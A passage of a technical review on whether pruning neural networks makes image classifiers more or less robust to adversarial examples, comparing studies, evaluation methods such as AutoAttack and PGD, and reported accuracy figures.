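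The attack also needs enough steps and several random starts. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used checklist, recommends doubling the number of steps to check that this causes no more errors. It also warns against relying on FGSM alone, which was never meant as a serious test. Tramèr and colleagues note that repeating an attack from new starting points can often lower accuracy by 10% or more. Random starts also help an attack find dormant units.

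Testing should include at least one attack that doesn't use gradients. Some of these use the class scores and others only the final label. They should do worse than a gradient-based attack, so if they do better, gradient masking is likely. Adversarial images transferred from another network are not a substitute for these attacks. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng treated transferred images as the strongest attack available without gradients, but *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) criticises that test as weak and not adaptive.

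If the network draws a new mask for each image, the attacker should average the gradient over many masks. The researcher should also run the defence exactly as its inventors describe it, because one wrong setting can greatly affect the results, as the erratum on stochastic activation pruning (SAP) shows. If the network draws one mask and keeps it, the attack needs no averaging, but the experiment should cover several such masks.

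The natural control is a random mask that removes the same number of units from each layer as the mask under test, followed by the same fine-tuning. If random removal raises robust accuracy just as much, the gain comes from the smaller network or the extra training, not from the inactivity of the deleted units. Dhillon and colleagues made a similar comparison by replacing SAP with dropout, which drops all activations with equal probability. Dropout gave little protection. But SAP's apparent protection was due to a failure of the attack, so the comparison doesn't show that small activations are the right ones to drop.

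Finally, the researcher should report clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy, because a network can become harder to fool just by getting worse at telling images apart. SAP and k-winners-take-all both lower clean accuracy by several percentage points, which affects users even when nobody attacks.

### Current practice

AutoAttack is still the standard test, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) says it is standard to report robust accuracy alongside clean accuracy, but warns that the result depends heavily on how the attack is set up.

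There is good evidence that AutoAttack is not enough by itself to test a defence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) studied a defence that adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. They attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255 and strengthened the attack in stages.

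| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, computed on a version with a simpler way of combining layers | 32.6% |
| The same, averaged over the randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

None of these techniques was new. The largest improvement came from computing the perturbation on a similar network with better gradients, the same idea that defeated SAP. Zhang and colleagues also checked the original evaluation by retraining the last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then counting how often the attack found one. The original attack found one only 60% of the time. A researcher could easily run the same check on a pruned network.

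An attack can also contain errors. An earlier version of the same paper reported results from perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget, and one of the defence's inventors discovered the mistake. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and use a separate program to check them against the original defence.

Some defences hold up under stronger testing. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. One failed under adaptive attacks, while another lost only a little accuracy. Against the second, the attack using the defence's true gradients was the strongest or close to it, as one would expect without gradient masking.

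Researchers have not agreed on a complete set of tests. *Auto-ART* (2026) proposes screening for gradient masking before running AutoAttack, and reports that testing under several norms revealed a worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points that testing under one norm had missed. It does not settle which tests should be compulsory. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. That may change, as *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which measures how well language models can write such attacks unaided, describes the task as hard but not out of reach.

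## Pruning networks trained only on clean images

Most experiments on pruning and robustness use methods designed for compression, which remove small weights or unimportant filters whether or not the units are inactive. These experiments still show whether a smaller network is harder to attack. In 2018, three groups compared networks trained only on clean images with pruned versions of them. Wang, Ding and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, found that pruning made networks easier to fool. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Defending DNN Adversarial Attacks with Pruning and Logits Augmentation*, found that it made them harder to fool. Guo and colleagues found that moderate pruning helped and heavy pruning hurt.

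Guo and colleagues noticed that the other two groups disagreed but did not explain why, and one of their peer reviewers complained about this. Guo and colleagues cite the second paper in a workshop version by Ye and colleagues.

### How much the pruning removes

Guo and colleagues tracked robustness over many rounds of pruning. They used the fully connected LeNet-300-100 and the convolutional LeNet-5 for MNIST, and a VGG-like network and a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10. In each round they removed a share of the remaining weights, smallest first, and retrained the network on clean images. They then computed four new attacks on the pruned network. They ran FGSM and a randomised version of it at ε = 0.1, along with Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which search for the shortest perturbation in Euclidean length that changes the label. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps towards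 the nearest decision boundary.

In all four networks, accuracy under FGSM and the average length of the perturbations rose with pruning, then fell sharply once too few weights remained. The length sometimes began to fall before clean accuracy did. Guo and colleagues show these results only as curves, but they give figures for two very sparse networks that they downloaded. The table lists these figures alongside the MNIST results of Wang, Ding and colleagues, who also computed the attack on the pruned network.

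| MNIST network | Parameters removed | Accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.1, before and after | Average DeepFool perturbation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 (Guo) | 98.2% | 26.6% to 38.2% | 1.39 to 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 (Guo) | 99.1% | 78.9% to 67.9% | 2.72 to 1.74 |
| Small convolutional network (Wang, Ding) | 98%, as single weights | 70.3% to 47.1% | – |
| The same network | 75%, as whole filters | 70.3% to 52.8% | – |

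The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that a convolutional network with 98% or 99% of its weights removed was easier to fool with FGSM at the same perturbation budget. Wang, Ding and colleagues deliberately tested the smallest network that had kept its clean accuracy, and did not report how ordinary networks performed after milder pruning. Their results for ordinary networks therefore cover only the heavy pruning at which Guo and colleagues also saw robustness drop.

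Wang, Ding and colleagues may have made the losses larger by the way they pruned. They removed all the pruned weights in one step and fine-tuned for ten epochs, while Guo and colleagues gave each network time to adapt after every round of pruning. Wang, Ding and colleagues' comparison also does not isolate the effect of pruning, because the original network had only ten epochs of training and the pruned one had 20.

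In the first row of the table, the result depends on which attack is used to measure robustness. The pruned LeNet-300-100 was clearly more robust to FGSM than the unpruned network, but DeepFool fooled it with smaller perturbations. The two attacks use different norms, so both results may be correct, though FGSM is the weaker test.

Wang, Ding and colleagues found similar losses on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network of 28 layers. Removing 94% of its weights lowered clean accuracy only from 95.2% to 94.7%, but accuracy under the mildest FGSM attack fell from 66.1% to 54.9%. Removing 60% of the parameters as whole filters lowered it to 49.9%. (The budgets in this table seem to be copied from the MNIST one. The text describes a budget of eight brightness steps.)

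### What a stronger attack leaves

At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, 40 steps of PGD reduced the accuracy of Wang, Ding and colleagues' original network to 0.3% and that of both pruned networks to zero. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced the original network's accuracy to 0.5% and the pruned networks' to zero. With perturbations this large, an ordinary network has practically no robustness for pruning to reduce, and pruning did not add any.

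The CIFAR-10 results of Wang, Wang and colleagues look more favourable. They took a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers and pruned it over 20 rounds, each time removing the smallest weights and retraining, until it was seven times smaller. Clean accuracy stayed at about 80%. They then added a second defence, "logits augmentation", which multiplies the weights of the last layer by a constant. The table gives the success rates of attacks computed on the same network they target. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps and is used here to target a particular wrong label.

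| Attack | Original network | Pruned | Pruned, with logits augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 84.6% | 70.3% | 24.6% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.25 | 87.1% | 80.9% | 25.0% |
| BIM, ε = 0.1 | 63.6% | 25.3% | 43.4% |
| BIM, ε = 0.25 | 65.7% | 19.3% | 41.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.5% | 85.0% | 83.9% |

The pruned network was probably less robust than this suggests. BIM succeeded less often on it at the larger budget than at the smaller one, which is a sign of gradient masking.

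The last column gives a stronger reason. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a positive constant scales the logits without changing their order, if the biases are small or grow by the same factor. Every image then keeps its label, so the network is as easy to fool as before. Yet the success rate of FGSM at ε = 0.25 fell from 80.9% to 25.0%. The larger logits probably made the network so confident that its gradients rounded to zero, in which case FGSM leaves the image unchanged. The average length of its perturbations at ε = 0.1 fell from 5.43 to 1.42, which is about what one would expect if three quarters of the images did not change.

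The 20 rounds of retraining may have caused a milder form of the same gradient masking. The Carlini-Wagner result is harder to explain this way, because that attack works on the logits. The attack needed an average perturbation of 3.55 on the pruned network, compared with 2.06 on the original, which may be a real gain. But it ran for only 100 iterations and failed on 15% of the images. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, a thorough search should succeed on almost all of the images and might also find smaller perturbations.

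On MNIST, where the same attack still succeeded on 97% of images after pruning, the average perturbation grew much less, from 2.03 to 2.28.

### Removing filters and layers

Jordao and Pedrini, in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, removed whole filters or layers from three CIFAR-10 networks and fine-tuned them on clean images for 200 epochs. To choose what to remove, they mainly used partial least squares, a statistical method that scores filters by how well their outputs predict the class. They removed 10% of the filters from the 56-layer ResNet56. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, under FGSM at ε = 8/255, with the attack computed on the pruned network.

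| Network | Filters removed | Layers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | +3.68 | +3.20 | +0.36 |
| MobileNetV2 | +0.64 | +1.44 | +1.05 |
| VGG16 | −2.21 | – | – |

Clean accuracy rose slightly in every case except when Jordao and Pedrini removed both filters and layers from ResNet56. They suggest that deeper networks benefit more from pruning because these networks have more parameters to spare. That fits the order of the three networks, but the networks also differ in design, and VGG16 has no connections that skip layers. The VGG-like network of Guo and colleagues did gain from pruning, but they removed individual weights rather than whole filters or layers.

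Even the largest of these gains is modest. ResNet56 had 21.60% accuracy under FGSM before pruning and 25.28% after, so FGSM still fooled the pruned network on most images. Jordao and Pedrini did not test either network against PGD, but the results of Wang, Ding and colleagues suggest that it would have reduced the accuracy of both to nearly zero at this perturbation budget.

### Perturbations computed on the other network

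The gain looks larger if the attacker doesn't know about the pruning. Jordao and Pedrini computed FGSM perturbations on the pruned and unpruned versions of ResNet56 and tested each set on both versions.

| Perturbations computed on | Accuracy of the unpruned network | Accuracy of the pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| the unpruned network | 21.60% | 32.73% |
| the pruned network | 33.91% | 25.28% |

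Perturbations computed on the unpruned network leave the pruned one with 32.73% accuracy, 11 points more than the unpruned network has under its own attack. Jordao and Pedrini count this in favour of pruning, but perturbations computed on the pruned network leave the unpruned one with even higher accuracy, 33.91%. Each network resists attacks designed for the other, so most of the extra gain comes from the mismatch between the network attacked and the network used to compute the perturbations. MobileNetV2 shows the same pattern. Its accuracy is 24% or 25% under attacks computed on the same version and 27% or 28% under attacks computed on the other.

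Wang, Wang and colleagues found a much larger difference with the Carlini-Wagner attack. It succeeded on 85.0% of CIFAR-10 images when they computed the perturbations on the pruned network, but on only 18.6% when they used the original network. Images from this attack lie only just across the decision boundary, so they transfer poorly.

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2018), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, studied transfer in more detail, because companies often ship compressed versions of private or public networks. They pruned LeNet-5 for MNIST and CifarNet, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, with a method that lets removed weights return if they grow large enough during retraining. After up to 350 epochs of retraining, they attacked each pruned network directly. They also tested perturbations made for the pruned network on the original, and perturbations made for the original on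 the pruned network. The attacks were DeepFool and two iterative variants of FGSM.

At moderate sparsity, perturbations computed on either the original or the pruned network usually fooled the other. Perturbations transfer less reliably between separately trained networks. When Zhao and colleagues trained two copies of each design from different random starts, 7% of the DeepFool images made for one LeNet-5 copy fooled the other, compared with 60% for CifarNet. A pruned network starts from the original's weights and apparently keeps many of its weaknesses.

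Perturbations generated on the original network were slightly less effective against a network pruned to around the sparsity at which clean accuracy begins to fall, but Zhao and colleagues describe this protection as marginal. The paper's results section describes perturbations generated on heavily pruned networks as ineffective against the original, but its conclusion describes them as effective. The results appear only in graphs, and the attack settings were fixed and chosen to show relative changes, so the experiments do not establish how robust any of the networks were.

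### Several strong attacks at small budgets

Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, ran the most careful comparison of this group. They used perturbation budgets small enough that the unpruned network still classified some attacked images correctly, because ordinary networks have no accuracy left at common budgets. They tried nine pruning rules, including random removal, on four networks. They computed every attack on the pruned network itself, using PGD with 40 steps and a random start, the Carlini-Wagner attack with up to 5,000 steps, and an attack that changes as few pixels as possible.

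The table gives their results for a ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, averaged over five runs. In each round, they removed the smallest half of the remaining weights across the whole network, then retrained it.

| Test | Unpruned | 50% of weights removed | 75% removed | 87.5% removed | 94% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.57% | 86.21% | 86.58% | 86.82% | 86.01% |
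| PGD, ε = 0.25/255 | 68.52% | 69.53% | 69.53% | 67.89% | 62.66% |
| PGD, ε = 0.5/255 | 55.23% | 56.88% | 56.25% | 52.42% | 42.81% |
| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 34.77% | 37.73% | 34.69% | 25.78% | 15.78% |

(The paper gives the gain at ε = 1/255 after the first round as 2.50 points, which does not match the accuracies.)

The losses at high sparsity are large and grow with the perturbation budget. With 94% of its weights removed, the network was still as accurate as the original on clean images, but its accuracy at ε = 1/255 had fallen by 19 points. This supports Wang, Ding and colleagues' warning that a network can lose robustness without losing clean accuracy, and the evidence here comes from a much better test.

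The gains at low sparsity are small enough that they could be due to chance. Merkle and colleagues used only 256 test images for this network, so each image changes the accuracy by 0.39 points. They also trained a separate set of unpruned networks for each of the nine pruning rules. These sets differed only in their random starting weights, yet their average clean accuracy ranged from 84.43% to 86.31%. If chance alone can produce a difference of almost two points between averages of five runs, gains of one or two points under PGD are weak evidence. However, the pruned networks in each run were made from the unpruned network they are compared with, which removes some of this variation.

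Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, some pruned networks were more robust than the original even at high sparsity. Removing the filters with the smallest weights worked best for moderate pruning, and removing random filters worked best for heavier pruning. Merkle and colleagues call this result intriguing but do not explain it. Heavy filter pruning also lowered accuracy on clean images considerably. When random filters were removed, clean accuracy fell from 86.31% to 80.35% at a compression rate of 16, and to 61.51% at a rate of 64.

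They conclude that a defender can find "sweet spots" where pruning improves both clean and robust accuracy. They may be right, but anyone who tries nine rules at six compression rates and picks the best will probably find some improvement by chance. They also tested no gradient-free attacks because they assumed that pruning does not cause gradient masking, although the results of Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining can cause such masking.

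### What the gains come from

All the gains described so far followed retraining. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) reviewed this literature in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* and regard retraining after pruning as crucial. They found two studies that reported gains, by Guo and colleagues and by Jordao and Pedrini, and point out that both retrained the pruned networks and neither tested PGD. They also report fairly consistent evidence that, beyond some critical amount of pruning, robustness declines before clean accuracy does.

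Retraining cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Wang, Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks and still saw losses. The amount of pruning and the strength of the attack explain more of it. The clearest losses came from very sparse networks, while the clearest gains came when mildly pruned networks were tested against FGSM or attacks with few steps. When Merkle and colleagues used a proper PGD attack at mild sparsity, they found gains of at most about three points.

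Jordao and Pedrini's experiments help separate the effect of removing particular units from the effects of other changes. They gave the pruned ResNet56 new random weights and trained it from scratch on clean images. Under FGSM, it was 3.64 points more accurate than the unpruned network with one training schedule and 1.64 points with another, compared with 3.68 points after pruning and fine-tuning. The retrained network kept only the shape of the pruned one, so the removal of inactive units cannot explain its gain. The gain may come from the network's smaller size or from variation between training runs, which cannot be ruled out because the paper gives no figures for repeated runs.

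They also compared five ways of choosing which filters to remove. One of them, ExpectedABS, is taken from a pruning method by Tan and Motani. It removes the filters with the lowest average activation on the training images, so it is a direct test of pruning by inactivity.

| Rule for choosing filters in ResNet56 | Change under FGSM | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average activation (ExpectedABS) | +4.29 | +0.51 |
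| Smallest weights | +3.75 | +0.38 |
| Partial least squares | +3.68 | +0.60 |
| Lowest rank of the activation map (HRank) | +3.18 | +0.39 |
| Least effect on the output probabilities (KL divergence) | +3.00 | +0.34 |

Pruning by inactivity came first, only about half a point ahead of removing the filters with the smallest weights. HRank, which also tends to remove inactive filters because a map of zeros has the lowest possible rank, came fourth. All five rules gave a gain of three or four points, so inactivity explains at most a small part of that gain. It would have been useful to include a random choice of filters in this table.

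Jordao and Pedrini prefer to explain this by regularisation, which means limiting a network so that it fits its training data less closely. This is plausible because clean accuracy also rose. But when they pruned over many rounds, the networks with the highest clean accuracy were not usually the most robust, and the strongest correlation between clean accuracy and robustness was only 0.31.

In one of their experiments, they removed a single filter at a time from a trained network, without retraining, and recorded whether accuracy under attack improved, however slightly. Under FGSM, 8% of the filters passed this test when no loss of clean accuracy was allowed, and 80% did when a loss of up to one point was allowed. Most of the filters whose removal helped were therefore probably in use on clean images, since removing a dead filter would not change clean accuracy. However, the published algorithm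 puts a filter in the "no loss" group only if clean accuracy rises, which would exclude dead filters from the 8%. The paper does not report how active the filters were.

Merkle and colleagues offer an explanation closer to the attack-surface argument. They suggest that adversarial examples exploit "blind spots", regions with little training data, and that mild pruning mostly removes the parts of a network responsible for them. This is a conjecture, because they did not measure which units their attacks used or which units the pruning removed.

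An experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests the opposite. They trained MNIST networks without removing any neurons, but penalised the total size of the activations so that more neurons would output zero. The table gives the average share of neurons feeding the last layer that were inactive, and the results of attacks on each network.

| Network | Inactive neurons | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Average DeepFool perturbation |
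|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45% | 98.20% | 28.6% | 1.32 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 76% | 98.27% | 39.9% | 1.59 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 95% | 97.96% | 21.0% | 1.14 |
| LeNet-5 | 51% | 99.11% | 73.9% | 2.78 |
| LeNet-5 | 98% | 99.19% | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.6% | 99.10% | 67.4% | 2.08 |

Up to a point, networks with more inactive units were harder to fool by both measures, whereas they should have been easier to fool if inactive units were a major weakness. This fits the earlier observation that a ReLU below zero blocks small changes to its input. Robustness declined at the highest levels of inactivity, possibly because those networks relied on too few active neurons. The evidence is limited because the attacks were weak and the penalty also changed the rest of the network. Guo and colleagues also did not delete the inactive neurons, which would have shown whether those neurons helped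 an attacker.

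## Pruning combined with adversarial training

Unlike ordinary training, adversarial training gives a network some robustness at the usual perturbation budgets, so the effect of pruning is easier to measure. Researchers have combined pruning with adversarial training mostly to fit robust networks onto small devices, but some also claim that the pruned network is more robust than the original.

### Training against the worst case

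Ordinary training lowers the loss on clean images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

min over θ of Σ [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

In adversarial training, the defender chooses weights that minimise the highest loss an attacker can cause by perturbing the images. Nobody can find this inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the defender approximates it with PGD, often for ten steps, and trains on the resulting images. After each weight update, the defender computes new perturbations for the next batch. With ten PGD steps, an update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

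An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network published in 2023 led the *RobustBench* leaderboard for a time, with 71.07% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy. It was a large WideResNet-70-16 variant trained with 50 million additional synthetic images. The record may well be higher now.

Studies of pruning use smaller networks and usually less data. Their unpruned, or *dense*, networks mostly reach 40% to 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 32% to 37% on ImageNet. Gains of one or two points from pruning are therefore small compared with what a larger network and more data can add.

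### Why small networks fail

A robust classifier has to keep its decision boundary at least ε away from each training image, which takes a more complicated boundary than only separating the images of different classes. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason pruning is harder to combine with robustness than with clean accuracy. The law of robustness also suggests that smooth classifiers need many parameters.

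Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, compared small networks trained from scratch with large ones pruned to the same size. The table shows one of their examples, apparently on MNIST.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary training | 98.25% | 0% |
| Small, adversarial training from scratch | 11.35% | 11.35% |
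| Four times as wide, pruned to the small size during adversarial training | 96.22% | 89.41% |

MNIST has 1,135 ones among its 10,000 test images, so the small network trained from scratch had presumably learned to label every image a 1. Ye and colleagues conclude that it lacked the capacity for robustness. But the pruned network is the same size and is robust, so a network of that size can evidently represent a robust classifier. Training the small network from scratch did not find one, even when it started from the larger network's initial weights.

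Their pruning method keeps two copies of the weights. Adversarial training changes the first copy, θ, while the second copy, z, has to be sparse. The loss includes the penalty

(ρ/2) · ‖θ − z + u‖²

which pulls θ towards z. After each update, the method computes θ + u, keeps the filters with the largest weights and sets the others to zero to get the new z. It then adds the remaining difference, θ − z, to u, which strengthens the pull on any filter that should be zero but isn't yet. This technique is called ADMM (alternating direction method of multipliers). It selects filters by the size of their weights and ignores how active they are.

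Ye and colleagues also found that adversarial training left VGG-16 with fewer weights near zero than ordinary training did, which should make the network harder to prune. But adversarial training set more activations to zero in the networks that Suri and Evans measured. If both findings hold generally, a robust network has more inactive units but fewer weights that a defender can safely delete.

### Learning which weights to keep

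Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, let the adversarial loss decide what to prune. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the dense network adversarially.
2. Give each weight an importance score, initially proportional to the weight divided by the largest weight in its layer.
3. Hold the weights fixed and train the scores. The network runs with only the highest-scoring weights switched on, PGD attacks this pruned network, and the resulting gradient updates all the scores.
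4. Delete the weights with the lowest scores, ignoring their signs.
5. Fine-tune the remaining weights adversarially.

A weight switched off in step 3 can return, because its score rises if switching it on would lower the adversarial loss. The initial scores matter a lot. When Sehwag and colleagues started from random scores and removed 90% of the weights, the pruned network was slightly less robust than a sparse network trained from scratch.

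The table shows results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. The dense network scored 82.7% on clean images and 51.9% under PGD.

| Method | 90% of weights removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 73.2% / 41.7% |
| Remove the smallest weights | 78.8% / 47.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 63.2% / 34.1% |
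| Train a sparse network from scratch | 74.7% / 45.6% | 71.5% / 42.3% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

HYDRA preserves much more robustness than the alternative pruning methods, but every pruned network is less robust than the dense one. On ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 4/255, removing 95% of a ResNet50's weights with HYDRA lowered accuracy under attack from 32.0% to 21.4%.

Larger networks lose less robust accuracy when their weights are pruned. Removing 90% of the weights lowered robust accuracy by only 0.3 points in a WideResNet-28-10, but by 1.4 or 2.0 points (the paper gives both figures) in the narrower WideResNet-28-4. Removing whole filters was much more harmful. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half of VGG-16's filters, accuracy under attack fell from 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA and to 34.7% when they chose the filters by weight size.

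In a few cases the pruned network was more accurate under attack than the dense one. On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, removing 90% of the weights from a WideResNet-28-4 raised its accuracy under attack from 60.1% to 62.8% and also improved its clean accuracy. With an older form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, pruning VGG-16 raised its accuracy under attack from 44.2% to 45.1% but lowered its clean accuracy from 79.4% to 76.6%.

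Fine-tuning may explain these gains. The dense networks were trained for 100 epochs, while the pruned ones had another 20 to learn the scores and another 100 of fine-tuning. Sehwag and colleagues do not report results for a dense network given the same extra training.

### A mask can create robustness

Another experiment by Sehwag and colleagues at first seems to be strong evidence for pruning as a defence. They started with a normally trained VGG-16 that had 95.0% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD attack. They used the adversarial loss to choose which half of its weights to remove, and did not fine-tune the rest. The pruned network had 43.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 51.9% for an adversarially trained network.

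The remaining weights were unchanged, so the deletions must have caused the gain. But the search used adversarial examples to decide which of the millions of weights to keep. This is itself a form of adversarial training, in which each weight can only be zero or its original value.

The same kind of search also works on untrained networks. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *S2AP* that a search removed 90% of the weights from a ResNet18 with random weights, and the resulting network had 34.42% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The search must have assembled a classifier from random weights rather than removed vulnerable parts and left useful ones, because the original network had no useful features. Much of the robustness that Sehwag and colleagues found may have arisen in the same way.

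Running the search on an adversarially trained network is a better test of whether that network contains parts that only help an attacker. When Sehwag and colleagues did this, again removing half of the weights without fine-tuning, accuracy under attack fell from 51.9% to 51.4%. If the network had contained many weights that mainly helped the attacker, a search designed to lower the adversarial loss should have found some of them.

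### Pruning the units that attacks distort

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, prune units instead of single weights. They define the vulnerability of a unit almost as DeepCloak does, as the average absolute difference between its outputs on clean and adversarial images. The vulnerability of a network, V, is the average of these values over the units in each layer and then over the layers. Unlike DeepCloak, the method learns its mask during adversarial training.

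For each batch, the method runs PGD against the masked network and then makes two updates. The first adjusts the weights to lower the classification loss plus a penalty proportional to V. The second adjusts the mask to lower the adversarial loss plus a term that favours switching units off. Each unit has a learned probability of staying on, and the method removes the unit when this probability becomes low.

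The method deletes units that contribute too little to classifying adversarial images. Idle units tend to disappear because switching them off does not harm classification. The formula for the mask contains no term for vulnerability, so the method does not directly target the most vulnerable units, and a vulnerable unit can survive if classification depends on it.

Madaan and colleagues note that pruning reduces vulnerability because a deleted unit outputs zero on both clean and attacked images. This makes the average vulnerability, V, a poor measure of what pruning achieves. Deleting a unit that helped the correct class would also lower V if the attack had changed that unit's output, while deleting a locally dead unit would leave V unchanged.

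The paper claims better robustness than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and better clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, with only a fraction of the parameters. If so, the combination improves robustness as well as preserving it. It is unclear how much of any gain comes from pruning, because the similar penalty that Zhang and colleagues used raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained VGG-16 under PGD by 2.4 points without removing any units. Piras and colleagues do not list this method among the 26 adversarial pruning methods in their survey, so their re-tests do not cover it.

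### Results under the same attack

Those 26 methods differ in when they prune. Some follow HYDRA and prune a trained network, others look for a sparse network before the main training, and others prune and restore weights during training. Piras and colleagues found that the original papers had tested only nine of the methods with AutoAttack, so they re-implemented the methods that had usable code and tested them on CIFAR-10 and SVHN at ε = 8/255.

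Most of the selection rules that the survey describes use weight size or a learned importance score, and none removes units because clean images rarely activate them. The survey therefore covers how much of a robust network a defender can remove, but contains little about choosing units by their inactivity.

The original papers often reported higher robustness than the re-test found. A ResNet18 with 90% of its weights removed by TwinRep had 49.30% accuracy under PGD in the original paper and 42.93% under AutoAttack in the re-test. Other differences on CIFAR-10 ranged from about two to six points. Retraining the networks may account for some of these differences, since Piras and colleagues could not always reproduce the published results even under similar conditions.

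The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack for three methods that prune individual weights after training. HARP is similar to HYDRA but also learns how much to prune from each layer.

| Network and method | Dense | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ADMM | 44.42% | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% |
| ResNet18, HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
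| ResNet18, HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| VGG16, ADMM | 41.59% | 39.92% | 38.44% | 31.30% |
| VGG16, HYDRA | 42.78% | 43.81% | 42.61% | 35.56% |
| VGG16, HARP | 45.09% | 42.83% | 41.21% | 42.02% |

Piras and colleagues give dense results for five such methods, which allows 30 comparisons between pruned and dense networks on CIFAR-10. The pruned network was less robust in 29 of them. The exception is HYDRA on VGG16 at 90%, which gained one point over its own dense network but was still less robust than the dense VGG16 used for HARP. Three of the five methods can also remove whole filters, and in all 18 of those comparisons the pruned network was less robust.

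Methods that prune during training are harder to judge because the benchmark has no dense baseline for them. One of these methods, FlyingBird, had the highest robust accuracy of any ResNet18 pruned by 90%, at 46.49%. HARP's dense network reached 49.48%, but the two methods train differently.

On SVHN there are more exceptions. HARP raised a ResNet18's robust accuracy from 42.08% to 45.95% by removing 95% of its weights, and to 46.80% by removing filters at a sparsity of 75%. But its dense network was weaker than HYDRA's dense ResNet18, which had 44.67% on the same data, so part of the apparent gain from pruning could come from better training. ADMM raised a VGG16's robust accuracy by half a percentage point, while clean accuracy fell from 78.99% to 62.25%.

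How much a method removes from each layer seems to matter at least as much as how it scores the weights. When Piras and colleagues removed the smallest 90% of weights from every layer of a ResNet18, robust accuracy was 39.69%. A simple rule that lets the share vary between layers raised it to 42.19%, only about a point below HYDRA. Complicated rules for finding a network's vulnerable parts may add little once the pruning is divided sensibly between layers.

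According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Liao and colleagues found in theory and experiments that sparse weights improve robustness when combined with adversarial training. The benchmark suggests that any such benefit is usually too small to offset what the network loses at 90% sparsity or more, but it does not test light pruning of individual weights.

### A more stable choice of weights

A small change to a learned score near the cut-off can change which weights are pruned. Suppose four weights have scores of 0.50, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.10, and a method keeps the top two. Raising the third score by 0.02 replaces the second weight with the third, and the loss may jump. Score-space sharpness-aware adversarial pruning (S2AP) tries to find scores for which such small changes raise the loss only slightly.

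At each step, the method computes a small change to the scores that raises the adversarial loss. It limits the change in each layer to a set fraction of the size of that layer's scores. It then calculates the gradient at the changed scores, updates the scores with it, and undoes the change. During fine-tuning, it does the same with the remaining weights. The method takes roughly 15% more computing time than HARP or HYDRA alone.

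The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for HARP, with and without S2AP, at 90% sparsity. "Mask only" means that the weights left after pruning keep their original values. These figures separate the effect of deleting weights from the effect of fine-tuning, which few other studies do.

| Network | Dense | HARP, mask only | HARP, fine-tuned | S2AP, mask only | S2AP, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
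| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 49.36% | 49.42% | 49.47% | 49.60% | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 45.09% | 41.69% | 45.53% | 42.11% | 46.26% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 50.12% | 50.56% | 50.52% | 50.79% | 51.83% |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 42.08% | 49.04% | 40.14% | 48.28% | 41.33% |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 45.71% | 47.30% | 49.16% | 46.28% | 49.49% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-28-4 | 42.35% | 45.89% | 34.70% | 46.31% | 31.00% |
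| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 36.82% | – | 24.05% | – | 25.61% |

(The paper gives a budget of 8/255 for all its tests. The ImageNet figures look more like results for 4/255, the budget that Sehwag and colleagues used.)

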